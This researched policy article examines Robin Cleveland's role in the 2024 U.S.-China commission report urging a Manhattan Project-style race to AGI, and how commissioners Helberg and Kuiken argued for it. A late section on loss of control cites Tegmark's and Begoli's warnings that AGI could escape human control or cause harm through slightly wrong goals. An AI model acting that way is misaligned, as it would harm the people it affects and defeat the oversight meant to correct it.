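# Robin Cleveland's public framing of the AGI race with China

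## The commission, its chairman and the 2024 AGI recommendation

Robin Cleveland, a former Senate aide, chaired the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2024. The commission is a bipartisan panel of twelve that advises the US Congress. On 19 November 2024 it released an annual report that urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. Cleveland signed the letter that sent the report to Congress and opened the event at which the commission presented it. Two fellow commissioners, Jacob Helberg and Michael Kuiken, made the case for the AGI program to reporters. Whether the proposal can be attributed to Cleveland as chair depends on who sits on the commission and what its members vote on.

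### An advisory body

Congress set up the commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations, the ordinary tariff terms the United States gives most trading partners. Kuiken says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved both but wanted someone to monitor China and the executive branch.

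The founding statute, which makes up most of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Charter*, directs members to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress on the national security implications" of trade and economic ties with China, a narrower purpose than the commission's output might suggest. Each report must cover eleven subjects, including weapons proliferation, Chinese military doctrine, cyber operations, currency management and the safety of imported food. The list does not name AI, but it includes the transfer of advanced technology and the modernization of China's armed forces.

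The commission can hold hearings, take sworn testimony and request information from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies. By 1 December each year it must send Congress a report with recommendations for Congress, the president or both. It cannot start or fund a program or give orders to a department, so a recommendation takes effect only if Congress legislates or the executive branch acts under powers it already has. The commission can influence policy only by persuasion. Kuiken, for instance, credits it with the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act. That bill, aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, had not yet passed when he spoke to ChinaTalk.

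According to the commission's 2025 announcement of a new member, the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each appoint three commissioners to renewable two-year terms. Each party's leaders therefore fill six seats. The members choose a chairman and a vice chairman from among themselves. Under the charter, every member, including the chairman, has one vote. The chairman calls the meetings and can hire temporary help, but cannot veto the text.

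### Cleveland's career and offices

In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, delivered at the release of the 2024 report, Cleveland (2024) thanked Senator Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky Republican who hired her in 1984 and appointed her to the commission in 2009. She spent most of her earlier career working for McConnell, including on the Intelligence, Foreign Relations and Appropriations committees. She was also counselor to the president of the World Bank and an associate director of the White House budget office. When she joined the commission, she was the principal of Olivet Consulting, according to the commission's announcement of her appointment. Her official commission biography says she later worked in the graduate school of education at George Washington University, earned a doctorate in counseling and became a psychotherapist in private practice. Her Senate committee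 work reasonably fits the legal call for commissioners with expertise in national security and US-China relations, but none of the posts in these biographies is in computing or AI.

*Former Commission Members*, the commission's record of who served in each annual report cycle, lists Cleveland in every cycle from 2009 to 2024. She was chairman for the 2018, 2020 and 2024 reports and vice chairman for the 2019 and 2021 reports. She and Carolyn Bartholomew traded the two offices each year from 2018 to 2021, which suggests that the chairmanship was a rotating duty more than a position of command. Cleveland was acting chairman by 1 February 2024, the date of the year's first hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), and the November annual report names her as chairman.

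Cleveland's last term ran to 31 December 2024. She is not among the twelve commissioners who approved the *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), published when Reva Price was chair and Randall Schriver was vice chair, and she is not on the commission's current list of members. Schriver and Kuiken led the commission when it released the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026. The 2024 report is therefore the last one that can be used as evidence of her views, and she did not vote on the commission's later work on AI.

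### What the commission asked for

The AGI recommendation stands first among the ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission asked Congress to set up and pay for a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a good deal more demanding than the first half of the definition. (An early article by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, has "usurp" in place of "surpass"; the commission's files now read "surpass".)

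Under the first of the recommendation's two specific actions, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, so they have trouble promising suppliers anything beyond that. Multiyear authority lets an agency sign for several years of work at once, and a company can use that contract to borrow and build. Cloud and data center companies matter here because they own much of the compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The commission wanted the contracts to move "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".

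The commission's second request was that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the highest rating in the US Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A factory must fill a DX order before an ordinary commercial order for the same part, even if the commercial order came first. The commission did not list the items. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, and one could argue for transformers and cooling equipment too, in which case hospitals and power companies might have to wait behind AI data centers for the same goods.

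The Manhattan Project was the secret American crash program that built the first nuclear bomb during the Second World War, and The Washington Times (2024) described the commission's model to its readers in similar terms. The comparison implies a state-funded sprint to reach a single goal before a rival. It only partly fits the commission's actual measures, which would have the government buy from private companies and do not mention a secret laboratory or public ownership of the result. Kuiken saw no mismatch, and told Axios in February 2025 that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program "were all contracts with industry".

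*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report, bases the case for racing on first-mover advantage, a lasting gain that goes to whoever develops or uses a technology first. The commission wrote that a country with a lead in key technologies, especially those with such advantages, "will tip the balance of power in its favor". The commission as a whole made this claim, which covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. It did not show there that AGI in particular would reward the first country to reach it.

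The chapter is in some tension with its first recommendation. It describes China as having "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" and cites Project 596, China's atomic bomb program, as an early case of techno-nationalism. It then recommends that Washington pick a technology and direct money and materials toward it. The two positions can be reconciled, because the chapter also credits Chinese state support with real successes in some industries and because the American program would work through competing private firms, but the commission did not explain this.

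### What the text leaves open

The recommendation includes no budget, timetable or lead agency. Its wording is the same in the list of key recommendations and the technology chapter. The only official it mentions is the secretary of defense, and only for the DX rating. It sets no test for when the program has succeeded and no safety conditions for contractors.

The commission's AGI recommendation, by far its most ambitious, was less specific than the neighboring ones, which makes the lack of detail hard to attribute to an advisory body's habit of leaving details to others. For an assessment of how well American intelligence could detect Chinese preparations for war, the commission named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and set a deadline of 180 days. For export controls, it proposed a task force with its own budget and staff, reporting to the national security advisor,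 and listed the departments that should send people. It gave oversight of Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies to the Department of Health and Human Services, and a quantum supply chain roadmap to the White House science office.

Kuiken told Axios that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". That division of labor is defensible, since the commission has no means of running a procurement. But it also means that nobody could tell from the proposal what the program would cost, which laboratories would take part, or on what terms. Commissioners could therefore vote for the general idea of an AGI program without settling any of the questions its supporters would be likely to disagree about.

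### How the commission adopted it

According to the transmittal letter, which Cleveland and Price signed, the commission held six public hearings during the year, heard 59 expert witnesses, received classified and unclassified briefings, and traveled to Taiwan and Japan. It made 32 recommendations, and the commissioners agreed that ten of them were the most important for Congress to act on. All twelve members voted to approve the report and submit it.

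The technology chapter drew on the 1 February hearing, which Helberg chaired jointly with Michael Wessel. Nine witnesses sat on three panels: the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and its progress in commercial applications. AGI is not in the title of any of these panels or of any of the six hearings, and the 2024 schedule shows no public hearing in which the commission weighed the case for and against an AGI program. The commission also used expert consultations and open-source research for the chapter, so it may have discussed the idea more fully in private.

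The AGI recommendation is number one of the ten that the commission described as "of particular significance". News reports called it the commission's "top" recommendation, but the commission did not write that the numbering was a ranking. Cleveland said in her opening statement that the commissioners had voted on which recommendations were particularly important, but neither she nor the transmittal letter gave a tally for any single item.

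The unanimous vote is good evidence that Cleveland was willing to send Congress a report containing the AGI recommendation, since she could have voted against the report. Presumably she did not find the proposal intolerable, and as a signatory she shares responsibility for it. The vote is much weaker evidence that she thought it the best of the 32 recommendations, or that she accepted every argument other members made for it, because members were voting on a long document full of other people's priorities.

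The second key recommendation shows how that can work. The commission asked Congress to end the de minimis exemption, which let imports worth less than $800 enter duty-free, for everything sold through online marketplaces. According to International Trade Today's *China Commission Advises Congress to End de Minimis, PNTR* (2024), commission member Kim Glas was chief executive of the National Council of Textile Organizations, which also requested this. The recommendation went further than anything Congress or the last two administrations had considered. This does not make it a bad recommendation or prove that Glas wrote it. But it would be wrong to infer from the unanimous vote that all twelve commissioners came to the report with a textile maker's view of small parcels, and the same caution applies to the AGI recommendation.

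Members' descriptions of the process support this. Leland Miller, a commissioner since the 2024 cycle, told ChinaTalk that the commissioners drive the agenda and have "different, overlapping priorities", while the staff push back when the evidence does not support a claim. Cleveland thanked the staff for their patience "as we work toward a bipartisan consensus of views".

### Who proposed it

Kuiken says he proposed the idea. Axios asked him whether the progress of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had made the matter feel more urgent. He recalled telling his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table" to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time with how advanced it was, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning.

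Kuiken joined the commission after nearly 23 years in the Senate, where he was national security adviser to the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and led work on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor production. That work gave him experience with a large federal program to speed up a strategic technology. The commission now lists him as a member of an advisory council at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, but does not say when he joined the council.

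The timing fits his account. Kuiken was not yet on the list of commissioners at the February hearing, and his commission biography (2024) is dated 10 May. The report is current to 11 October. If he made the proposal as a sitting commissioner, he most likely did so between spring and early autumn of 2024, after the commission had held its main technology hearing.

Kuiken was recalling his own part in an interview that Axios edited and condensed, and another commissioner might remember the order of events differently. Schriver, who had also voted on the 2024 report, took part in the same interview, and nothing in the published version contradicts Kuiken. The available evidence suggests that the AGI recommendation began with Kuiken, a Democratic appointee in his first year on the commission. Cleveland, a Republican appointee in her sixteenth report cycle, voted for the report that included it.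 Her prepared remarks at the release don't mention AGI or the Manhattan Project, so they don't help establish where the recommendation came from.

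## What Cleveland said about AI and China

Cleveland presented the 2024 report as mainly about trade. At the release, she said she would cover some of the economic findings and Vice Chair Reva Price would then cover security and foreign affairs. AI appears once in her prepared text, in a list.

### Exports and small parcels

Cleveland began by saying that Xi Jinping had intensified efforts to control the public, the Communist Party, the economy and the state. She said this deprives Chinese citizens of wages and jobs and "sustains an aggressive export led growth model" that relies on the rest of the world to absorb what China's factories overproduce. She did not explain the connection, but presumably poorly paid households buy less, which leaves more to sell abroad. She first brought up technology here, saying that in recent years the surplus had been concentrated in advanced technology. She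 said the strategy's political purpose was to protect China from export controls and sanctions while making other countries more dependent on its supply chains.

Cleveland said American policy had not kept up. For decades, she said, Washington had played "whack-a-mole", working through international organizations and their guidelines while China found new ways around the law. As an example, she said officials and expert witnesses had told the commission that US agencies do not know what is in most small parcels from China, which might hold a toy with toxic paint, counterfeit clothing made with slave labor, or enough fentanyl to kill someone. She gave no figure for how many parcels are dangerous. She said the administration could already stop the flow under existing authority, but she also pointed to "a strong recommendation on legislative action", the only one of the 32 recommendations she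 singled out.

### Four sentences on technology

Cleveland then spent a four-sentence paragraph on technology. She said that the report had also focused on technology competition, and that China was investing more and "accelerating efforts" in semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology, among other areas. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's technology chapter has a slightly different list, with battery storage in place of semiconductors. Her list suits a speech that goes on to discuss export controls, since chips are the best-known target of American controls on China.

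Cleveland said that, "for any country", progress in these fields "will define both economic opportunity and the successful leverage of security power". An advocate of racing to AGI could accept that as a first premise, but would also have to show that the first country to reach AGI gains an advantage that the second cannot soon erase, that China is pursuing the same goal, and that the contest will be settled within some period. Cleveland argued none of this. Two countries can make progress at the same time, and "for any country" reads more like a general rule about technology and power than a warning about a race. Her remark that China was accelerating does suggest competition, but across four large fields, and one could say the same of almost any ambitious industrial policy. She also did not repeat the claim in the commission's technology chapter that a lead in key technologies tips the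 balance of power, although she had voted for it.

It is fairly safe to say that Cleveland treated AI as one important technology among several. Her remarks may not support a stronger reading, because she was summarizing a long chapter in a few lines, and "the successful leverage of security power" is vague enough that it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

In the last of the four sentences she turned to remedies. She named four policy areas that needed constant review and new ideas:

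- export controls, which limit what companies may sell to China
- controls on imports of information and communications technology, which can keep Chinese equipment and software out of American networks
- reviews of outbound investment, meaning American money going into Chinese companies
- coordination of strategy with partners, without which a buyer in China may simply get the same product from another country

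The first three correspond to actual recommendations. According to Fox News (2024), the commission wanted stronger controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, a ban on some technologies under Chinese control, such as humanoid robots, and a new office to oversee investment in countries of concern. All of these measures would slow China down or reduce American exposure to it. None would pay for American AI research or data centers, as the AGI recommendation would. The two approaches are compatible, and the commission recommended both, but Cleveland mentioned only the restrictive one. (She did introduce her list with "including", so she was not claiming that it was complete.)

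### Why she left out AGI

Cleveland did not mention AGI or the Manhattan Project in the statement. Her division of labor with Price does not explain this well, although a program that gives AI suppliers the Pentagon's highest priority rating could easily count as a security matter. Price (2024), in *Opening Statement of Reva Price, Vice Chair*, covered China's support for Russia and Iran, its pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines, Hong Kong, and China's efforts to make its economy sanctions-proof. She said that China was building up its technological strength, and gave surveillance, reconnaissance and electronic warfare as military examples, but she did not mention AI. She came closest to the idea of a race when she described American efforts, alongside allies, "to ensure our own continued competitiveness" as critical. Cleveland had also taken the technology findings herself, so if either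 of them was going to present the AGI program, it should have been Cleveland.

Lack of time is a better explanation. Both statements are short, and neither speaker went through the recommendations. Cleveland also left out the proposal to end permanent normal trade relations with China, which Fox News reported in its first sentence as a first for the commission. That proposal is economic and belonged in her half of the presentation. Since she skipped it in a speech about trade, her omission of the AGI program is weak evidence of what she thought about AGI. The web page for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) also omits AGI from its list of the year's topics, which begins with "U.S.-China emerging tech competition."

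She may also have left the subject to the commissioners who cared most about it, which would fit Kuiken's account of having proposed it. Or she may have had doubts, though nothing in her text supports that or rules it out.

The questions after the statements could help settle this. NTD streamed the event live as *US–China Economic and Security Review Commission Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2024), but there appears to be no published transcript of the questions and answers. If a reporter asked Cleveland about the AGI program, her answer would be better evidence of her views than anything in the prepared text.

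### How the press used her

Press quotations of Cleveland on the 2024 report are scarce. Fox News quoted her on "whack-a-mole" trade policy, on dangerous parcels and on the need for legislation, and every sentence it quoted is in her prepared statement. For the AGI proposal it quoted the report. (It did not do so very carefully: the article gives the abbreviation as "AG" and the number of recommendations as 83.)

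The article's paragraph on AI, which refers to an "urgent need" for American progress, comes straight after three paragraphs of Cleveland's remarks, so a quick reader could easily assume she was still the source. She did not use the word "urgent" about AI or anything else.

Journalists who wanted a commissioner to explain the AGI program quoted commissioners other than Cleveland. Helberg made the remark to Reuters about first users of new technology shifting the balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024). For *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Axios interviewed Schriver and Kuiken after Cleveland had left the commission.

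### The 2019 hearing on Chinese AI

Cleveland had discussed Chinese AI at greater length five years earlier. On 7 June 2019, as vice chairman of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, she co-led a hearing with Commissioner Thea Lee. The commission published the transcript as *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). Cleveland admitted that the technical issues had made it "a tough hearing to prepare for."

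Her theme that day was military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of linking commercial production and academic research to military programs. She said that Xi had chaired a special body to coordinate it since 2017, and that it featured in each of China's major industrial plans, including the one for AI. The policy worried her because, she said, military needs used to drive technical advances, but commercial products were increasingly at the leading edge of military development. An American university or company working with a civilian partner in China could therefore find that the Chinese military was free to use the results. She concluded that achieving and maintaining leadership in the technologies under discussion (AI, new materials and new energy) was "a matter not only of economic but also strategic advantage".

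She then chaired the panel on AI, which was close to a debate over whether the United States was in a race. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security testified that Chinese military writings and Xi's remarks suggested an ambition to overtake the American military. She also warned that because AI's effects on weapons are hard to measure, each side tends to assume the worst about the other, which could feed an arms race. Helen Toner of Georgetown University compared AI to earlier waves of software, which changed war and society greatly without a sudden turning point. Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University said that between 2003 and 2015 the United States had seven times as many military patents mentioning autonomous or unmanned systems as China did. When a commissioner asked about the lessons of Sputnik, Ding said that the United States might have overestimated Soviet technology and that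 its response had perhaps raised the risk of war, although it had also led to the research agency that became DARPA.

Several of these points bear directly on a program to race to AGI, but the session transcript shows little of what Cleveland thought of them. She spent the discussion keeping time for eight other commissioners, and she asked the AI panel's members only one question, whether Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI came out in Chinese or English. At the end she said she had "lots and lots of questions" and would submit them in writing.

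### The February 2024 hearing

She asked much more at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing on emerging technologies on 1 February 2024. During the first panel, on Chinese information technology in the United States, she started by asking how TikTok could collect data from websites it does not own. Ivan Tsarynny, who runs the security company Feroot, explained that businesses that advertise on TikTok install a small tracker, or pixel, on their own sites to measure results, and that it often stays there long after the campaign ends. Cleveland replied that virtually every company does this and that what matters is where the data goes. She was more interested in which Chinese company would be the next problem. She brought up the shopping platforms Temu and Shein, and asked whether anyone had assessed the ten largest Chinese companies of this kind. She also recalled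 that two years earlier the administration had thought the risk from the payment app Alipay was largely confined to Chinese citizens in the United States, and asked whether that had changed.

Cleveland asked whether any export control covered the refrigerators and lasers that quantum computers depend on. Edward Parker, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, said that no broad control applied to quantum technology specifically. Much of the equipment comes from Japan and Europe, so she suggested that controls would need Japanese and European cooperation, and Parker agreed. She also asked whether it was a greater risk that Chinese companies were closing their quantum laboratories and leaving the field to the state. Parker thought not, and cautiously took the closures as good news about China's competitiveness. In the biotechnology session, she asked what the United States stood to lose from state-owned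 ChemChina's purchase of Syngenta, a major seed supplier.

In these exchanges, Cleveland's own questions raise export controls, imported information technology and cooperation with partners, which quite closely match the remedies she would name in November. This suggests that her list was not just boilerplate.

Cleveland's main question about AI was how it would affect command in the Chinese military. American planners have long assumed that decisions come from the top leadership in Beijing. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security had written that some Chinese officers might distrust AI because it loosens that control, and Cleveland asked whether it would shift decisions toward commanders in the field. Stokes thought it could go either way. Mid-level officers might avoid systems that fail unpredictably, since they would have to answer for the results both politically and militarily.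 But leaders who don't trust their officers might use AI to make every decision at the top and have machines pass it down. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND worried that Xi, who has publicly criticized the officer corps, might accept a "magical AI system" on the grounds that it couldn't be worse. Cleveland then asked what signs would show this happening, and suggested that one might be the removal of a whole layer of military leadership. Stokes said analysts were still working on such measures and did not yet know which systems the Chinese military had in the field.

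Her question was good, and more specific than anything in her November statement, but it was about how an existing institution might use fairly ordinary military AI. She did not ask who would build the most capable system first, or what would happen if China did.

### Whether her view changed

There is little sign that Cleveland's framing changed between 2019 and 2024. In 2019 she tied leadership in technology to economic and strategic advantage, and in November 2024 she tied progress in technology to economic opportunity and security power. If anything, the earlier wording is closer to the language of a race, because leadership is a position that one country holds over others. The shift from "leadership" to "progress" may mean nothing, especially if staff drafted both texts. Her concerns did vary with the occasion, from research leaking to the Chinese military in 2019 to consumer data, supply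 chains and military command in February 2024. The evidence on AI specifically is limited to an opening statement in 2019, one line of questioning in February 2024 and a single word in a list that November. It shows a long-standing interest in technology as a source of national power, but not whether she came to think of AGI as a separate problem, or thought about it much at all.

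## How Helberg and Kuiken argued for racing to AGI

Helberg and Kuiken did treat AGI as a separate problem. They made most of the public case for the commission's first recommendation, and both based it on competition with China. Their case is short, and anyone assessing it has to fill in some of the steps, because Helberg gave Reuters only a few sentences and Kuiken spread his remarks over the release event, an interview and a think tank panel.

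### Helberg's interview with Reuters

On 19 November 2024, the day the commission released its report, Helberg told Martina and Tong of Reuters that "countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. He also said that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese "extremely seriously". The article has an ellipsis between the last two remarks, so he may have offered evidence that the reporters left out.

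Helberg saw energy infrastructure as a significant bottleneck because training large AI models takes a great deal of power. His one practical suggestion was that faster permits for data centers might be one way for government and industry to speed up AI development together. This is modest next to the Manhattan Project, since permit reform costs the Treasury little and would help anyone building a data center, whether or not they were trying to reach AGI.

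Reuters disclosed that Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American military. According to his Milken Institute biography, *Jacob Helberg*, he sat on the commission from 2022 to 2024 and was an early investor in several fast-growing technology companies. Large government contracts for AI companies could plausibly benefit firms like these. Such an interest is a reason to want evidence for an argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The Senate considered him for a State Department job in June 2025. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nominations* (2025), Senator Jeanne Shaheen said his ethics agreement listed AI as a potential conflict of interest and asked how he would counter China if he had to recuse himself.

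Helberg appears to have publicly argued for the AGI program itself only in the Reuters interview. His written testimony for the Senate hearing, *Statement of Jacob S. Helberg* (2025), has nearly the same sentence about rapid technological change and the balance of power, but it omits the part about being first and does not mention AGI or a Manhattan Project.

Helberg has been under secretary of state for economic affairs since October 2025. He leads Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. At the Hudson Institute's event *Pax Silica* in January 2026, he said that winning the AI race meant winning on innovation, market share and supply chains, and that "exquisite technology that no one uses" would not win it. The next month, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*, he told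 a House panel that whichever country controlled AI's "industrial foundation" would "lead the century". He was still arguing for first place, but now in factories and customers more than in a single capability. This is weak evidence of a change in his views, because supply chains are his job.

### Kuiken's remarks

Kuiken, who says he proposed the program, argued for it more directly. Speaking about the report in November 2024, he said that being the first mover on AGI was critical. He thought the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government got there first. The Washington Times quoted him as calling it "an imperative" to get to the front of the line.

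Three months later he told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". He repeated his advice to fellow commissioners to expect surprises from China, and said the government therefore needed to act with "some level of decisiveness". At a Center for a New American Security event in May 2025, he went further, saying of the Chinese that "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so, according to The Washington Times (2025).

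Assuming that China is further ahead than it looks is a reasonable precaution, since a government that waits for proof of a secret program may wait too long. But the assumption is a weaker argument for a particular amount of spending. If Americans should always make it, no observation of Chinese AI could ever justify slowing down, and the same rule would support a crash program in quantum computing or biotechnology.

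### The premises of the case

Neither man set the argument out formally. To get from their remarks to the commission's recommendation, one needs something like the following premises:

- AGI is attainable, and reasonably soon.
- The first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage.
- China is trying to reach it.
- A state program would get the United States there sooner than private companies would on their own.

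Both men assumed that AGI is attainable. Kuiken's remark about where everyone is headed describes what developers are aiming for, which is slightly different from saying they can build it. But AI has since advanced so far that this assumption is now the easiest of their premises to accept.

Kuiken stated the claim of a lasting advantage outright. Helberg supported it with a fairly cautious historical generalization, in which "can often" is much weaker than "perpetual". Helberg was more definite about China, saying flatly that it was racing, while Kuiken mostly argued that the United States should plan as if it might be. Whether the evidence shows that China is racing is a separate question from whether a race would be worth winning.

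Kuiken also made most of the case for the state program. Helberg's point about permits supports government help for data centers, but it doesn't show that a program dedicated to AGI is needed.

### Whether a lead would last

The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for a perpetual advantage. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and being first mattered a great deal in the war with Japan. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. In those four years, the American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from consolidating its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin.

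A supporter could reply that AGI, unlike a bomb, could help build its own successor. A system as good as the best human scientists could do AI research, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. This seems to be the best argument for the premise, but neither Helberg nor Kuiken made it in these remarks. It still depends on whether the leader's systems improve faster than a rival can copy them, and on whether the leader uses its advantage to do something the rival cannot later undo.

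*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the company Gladstone AI, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. The claim is hard to check because it relies on interviews with laboratory staff, intelligence officers, hackers and others. If it is even partly right, China might be able to copy an American breakthrough quickly. Gladstone still accepts that superintelligence could give "an unmatched strategic advantage" to whoever builds and controls it, and treats the espionage as a reason for the government to help secure the laboratories.

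In May 2025, Kuiken told his audience to learn from DeepSeek's sudden gains, but this example somewhat weakens his argument for racing, because DeepSeek was a follower that caught up quickly. If China can close a gap before American intelligence can notice, an American lead in AGI could disappear the same way. To argue otherwise, Kuiken would have to explain why reaching AGI first would prevent others from catching up.

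Another objection is that the commissioners had the wrong kind of lead in mind. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a RAND fellow and former diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, call it "dangerous and misguided" to think of AGI as a wonder weapon that gives a decisive advantage simply by existing. They expect it to be a general-purpose technology, and they cite Jeffrey Ding's argument that national power depends mainly on how well a country spreads technology through its economy. Helberg's sentence to Reuters fits this view quite well, because he spoke of the first countries to *exploit* a period of change. A country could be second to invent AGI and still be first to use it widely, a possibility that Kuiken's version excludes because it makes everything depend on who gets there first.

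Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage. According to Fortune (2025), the three favor deterrence, transparency and international cooperation over a push modeled on the Manhattan Project.

This objection is stronger the more seriously one takes Kuiken's premise that second place means permanent disadvantage. A Chinese leader who agreed with him would have a strong reason to act before the race was decided, and a publicly announced American program would provide both a target and a motive to start a Chinese one. How much this matters depends on whether China could disable an American project, which is uncertain. A successful private laboratory might also look just as threatening to Beijing as a government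 program.

At the May 2025 event, Kuiken mentioned people in Washington who fear setting off something like a nuclear arms race, and answered that "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space". He may well have been right, but that does not show that "pouring resources" into the race, as he recommended, is safe, because an existing arms race can still become faster and more dangerous.

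### What a state program would add

At the same event, Kuiken estimated the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over a number of years, a figure missing from the commission's recommendation. This is small compared with the programs he likened it to. Chessen and Martell put both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion a year today. They also wrote that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, more than three times Kuiken's highest estimate for the whole program.

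Multiyear contracts, priority ratings and faster permits could help companies build sooner even if the sums were small. Schriver made a related argument at the event, saying that Washington would have to change how it buys technology and that it had a role "even if it's going to be the private sector" that leads. This is a sensible case for government help with specific obstacles, but it does not establish that the obstacles are large enough for a state program to change who reaches AGI first. Neither commissioner estimated how much time the program would save.

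Chessen and Martell worry that the United States might lose a Manhattan-style race. Progress in AI requires huge investments in chips, data centers and power, and they think China excels at such mega-projects. They cite its plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and an expansion of annual power generation five times that of the United States. They believe American export controls give the United States a clear advantage in compute, but that China can partly make up for it by using many older chips and using them more efficiently.

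This argument proves less than it seems to. If AI depends on power and data centers, the United States has to build them whatever it calls the program, and Chessen and Martell themselves recommend heavy federal investment in energy. They consider American leadership in AGI vital, and their alternative is a public, civilian effort modeled on Apollo. It would also fund AI education, research into approaches that companies neglect, safety and security work, a national data infrastructure, and diplomacy with China to prevent escalation.

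Chessen and Martell object mainly to secrecy and military control, which they think would make the public distrust AI as it came to distrust nuclear power. The commission had not asked for a secret military laboratory, so part of the disagreement is over the program's name. They also disagree on substance, because the commission's program had one goal, acquiring AGI, while most of what Chessen and Martell want to fund would be useful even if AGI took much longer than expected.

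### Loss of control and regulation

Axios asked the commissioners how they had considered the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the capability, and that "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added that there were definitely risks along the way and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues".

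The first part of Kuiken's answer, his preference for American democracy, doesn't address the fear that no government could control AGI once it existed. The physicist Max Tegmark had raised this objection the day after the report came out, calling an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). If Tegmark is right, the winner gets nothing it can use, and Kuiken's preference has no bearing on the outcome. The preference matters a lot if AGI turns out to be controllable, but Kuiken needed to say why he expected that, or what the program would do to make it more likely, and he left both for later.

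One of the people worried about this was Edmon Begoli, who founded the AI security research center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Tennessee lab created by the original Manhattan Project. He told The Washington Times that he was more concerned about a system so good at its task that it does harm because its goals are slightly wrong, and that he did not picture a big mind trying to kill humans. A race makes such a mistake more likely if it shortens the time for testing.

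Axios then asked whether a race to AGI called for more robust regulation. Schriver said the Trump administration wanted to "unleash the great minds of the country" but was not "completely allergic to regulations in a field like this as things unfold". The lack of regulation did not concern him at that point. He would worry more if the United States were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". He clearly ranked the two risks, but his position assumes there will be time to regulate later, which is hard to reconcile with Kuiken's warning that the decisive moment could arrive without notice.

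### The proposal in Washington

Others in Washington also wanted such a program. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president, recommended "moonshot" programs for AGI modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* two months later, founded the organization. When Axios spoke to Kuiken and Schriver in February, commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials, and Congress was mostly occupied with its budget bill.

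There is little sign that Congress or the administration adopted the program as the commission wrote it. After the 2025 report came out, ChinaTalk asked for the case that Congress influences China policy. Kuiken's examples included semiconductor subsidies, sanctions and investment screening, but not AGI. Parts of the program may still have been adopted, since a defense bill can include a multiyear contract or a priority rating without anyone calling it an AGI program.

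In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up scientific research with AI, and likened its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Its purpose was scientific discovery, though, not reaching AGI before China. Speaking about supply chains at the Hudson Institute, Helberg, by then in office, said that the government does "less of a good job" when it tries to build things in-house, and that the Pax Silica projects should be in private hands. In July 2026 he drew a similar contrast for AI itself, between China's state-led approach and America's "incredible companies", according to Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep ...*.

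The government could control who used a leading, privately developed model even though it had not funded the work. In early June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, citing national security, and restored access three weeks later. Helberg defended the restrictions as protection for critical infrastructure.

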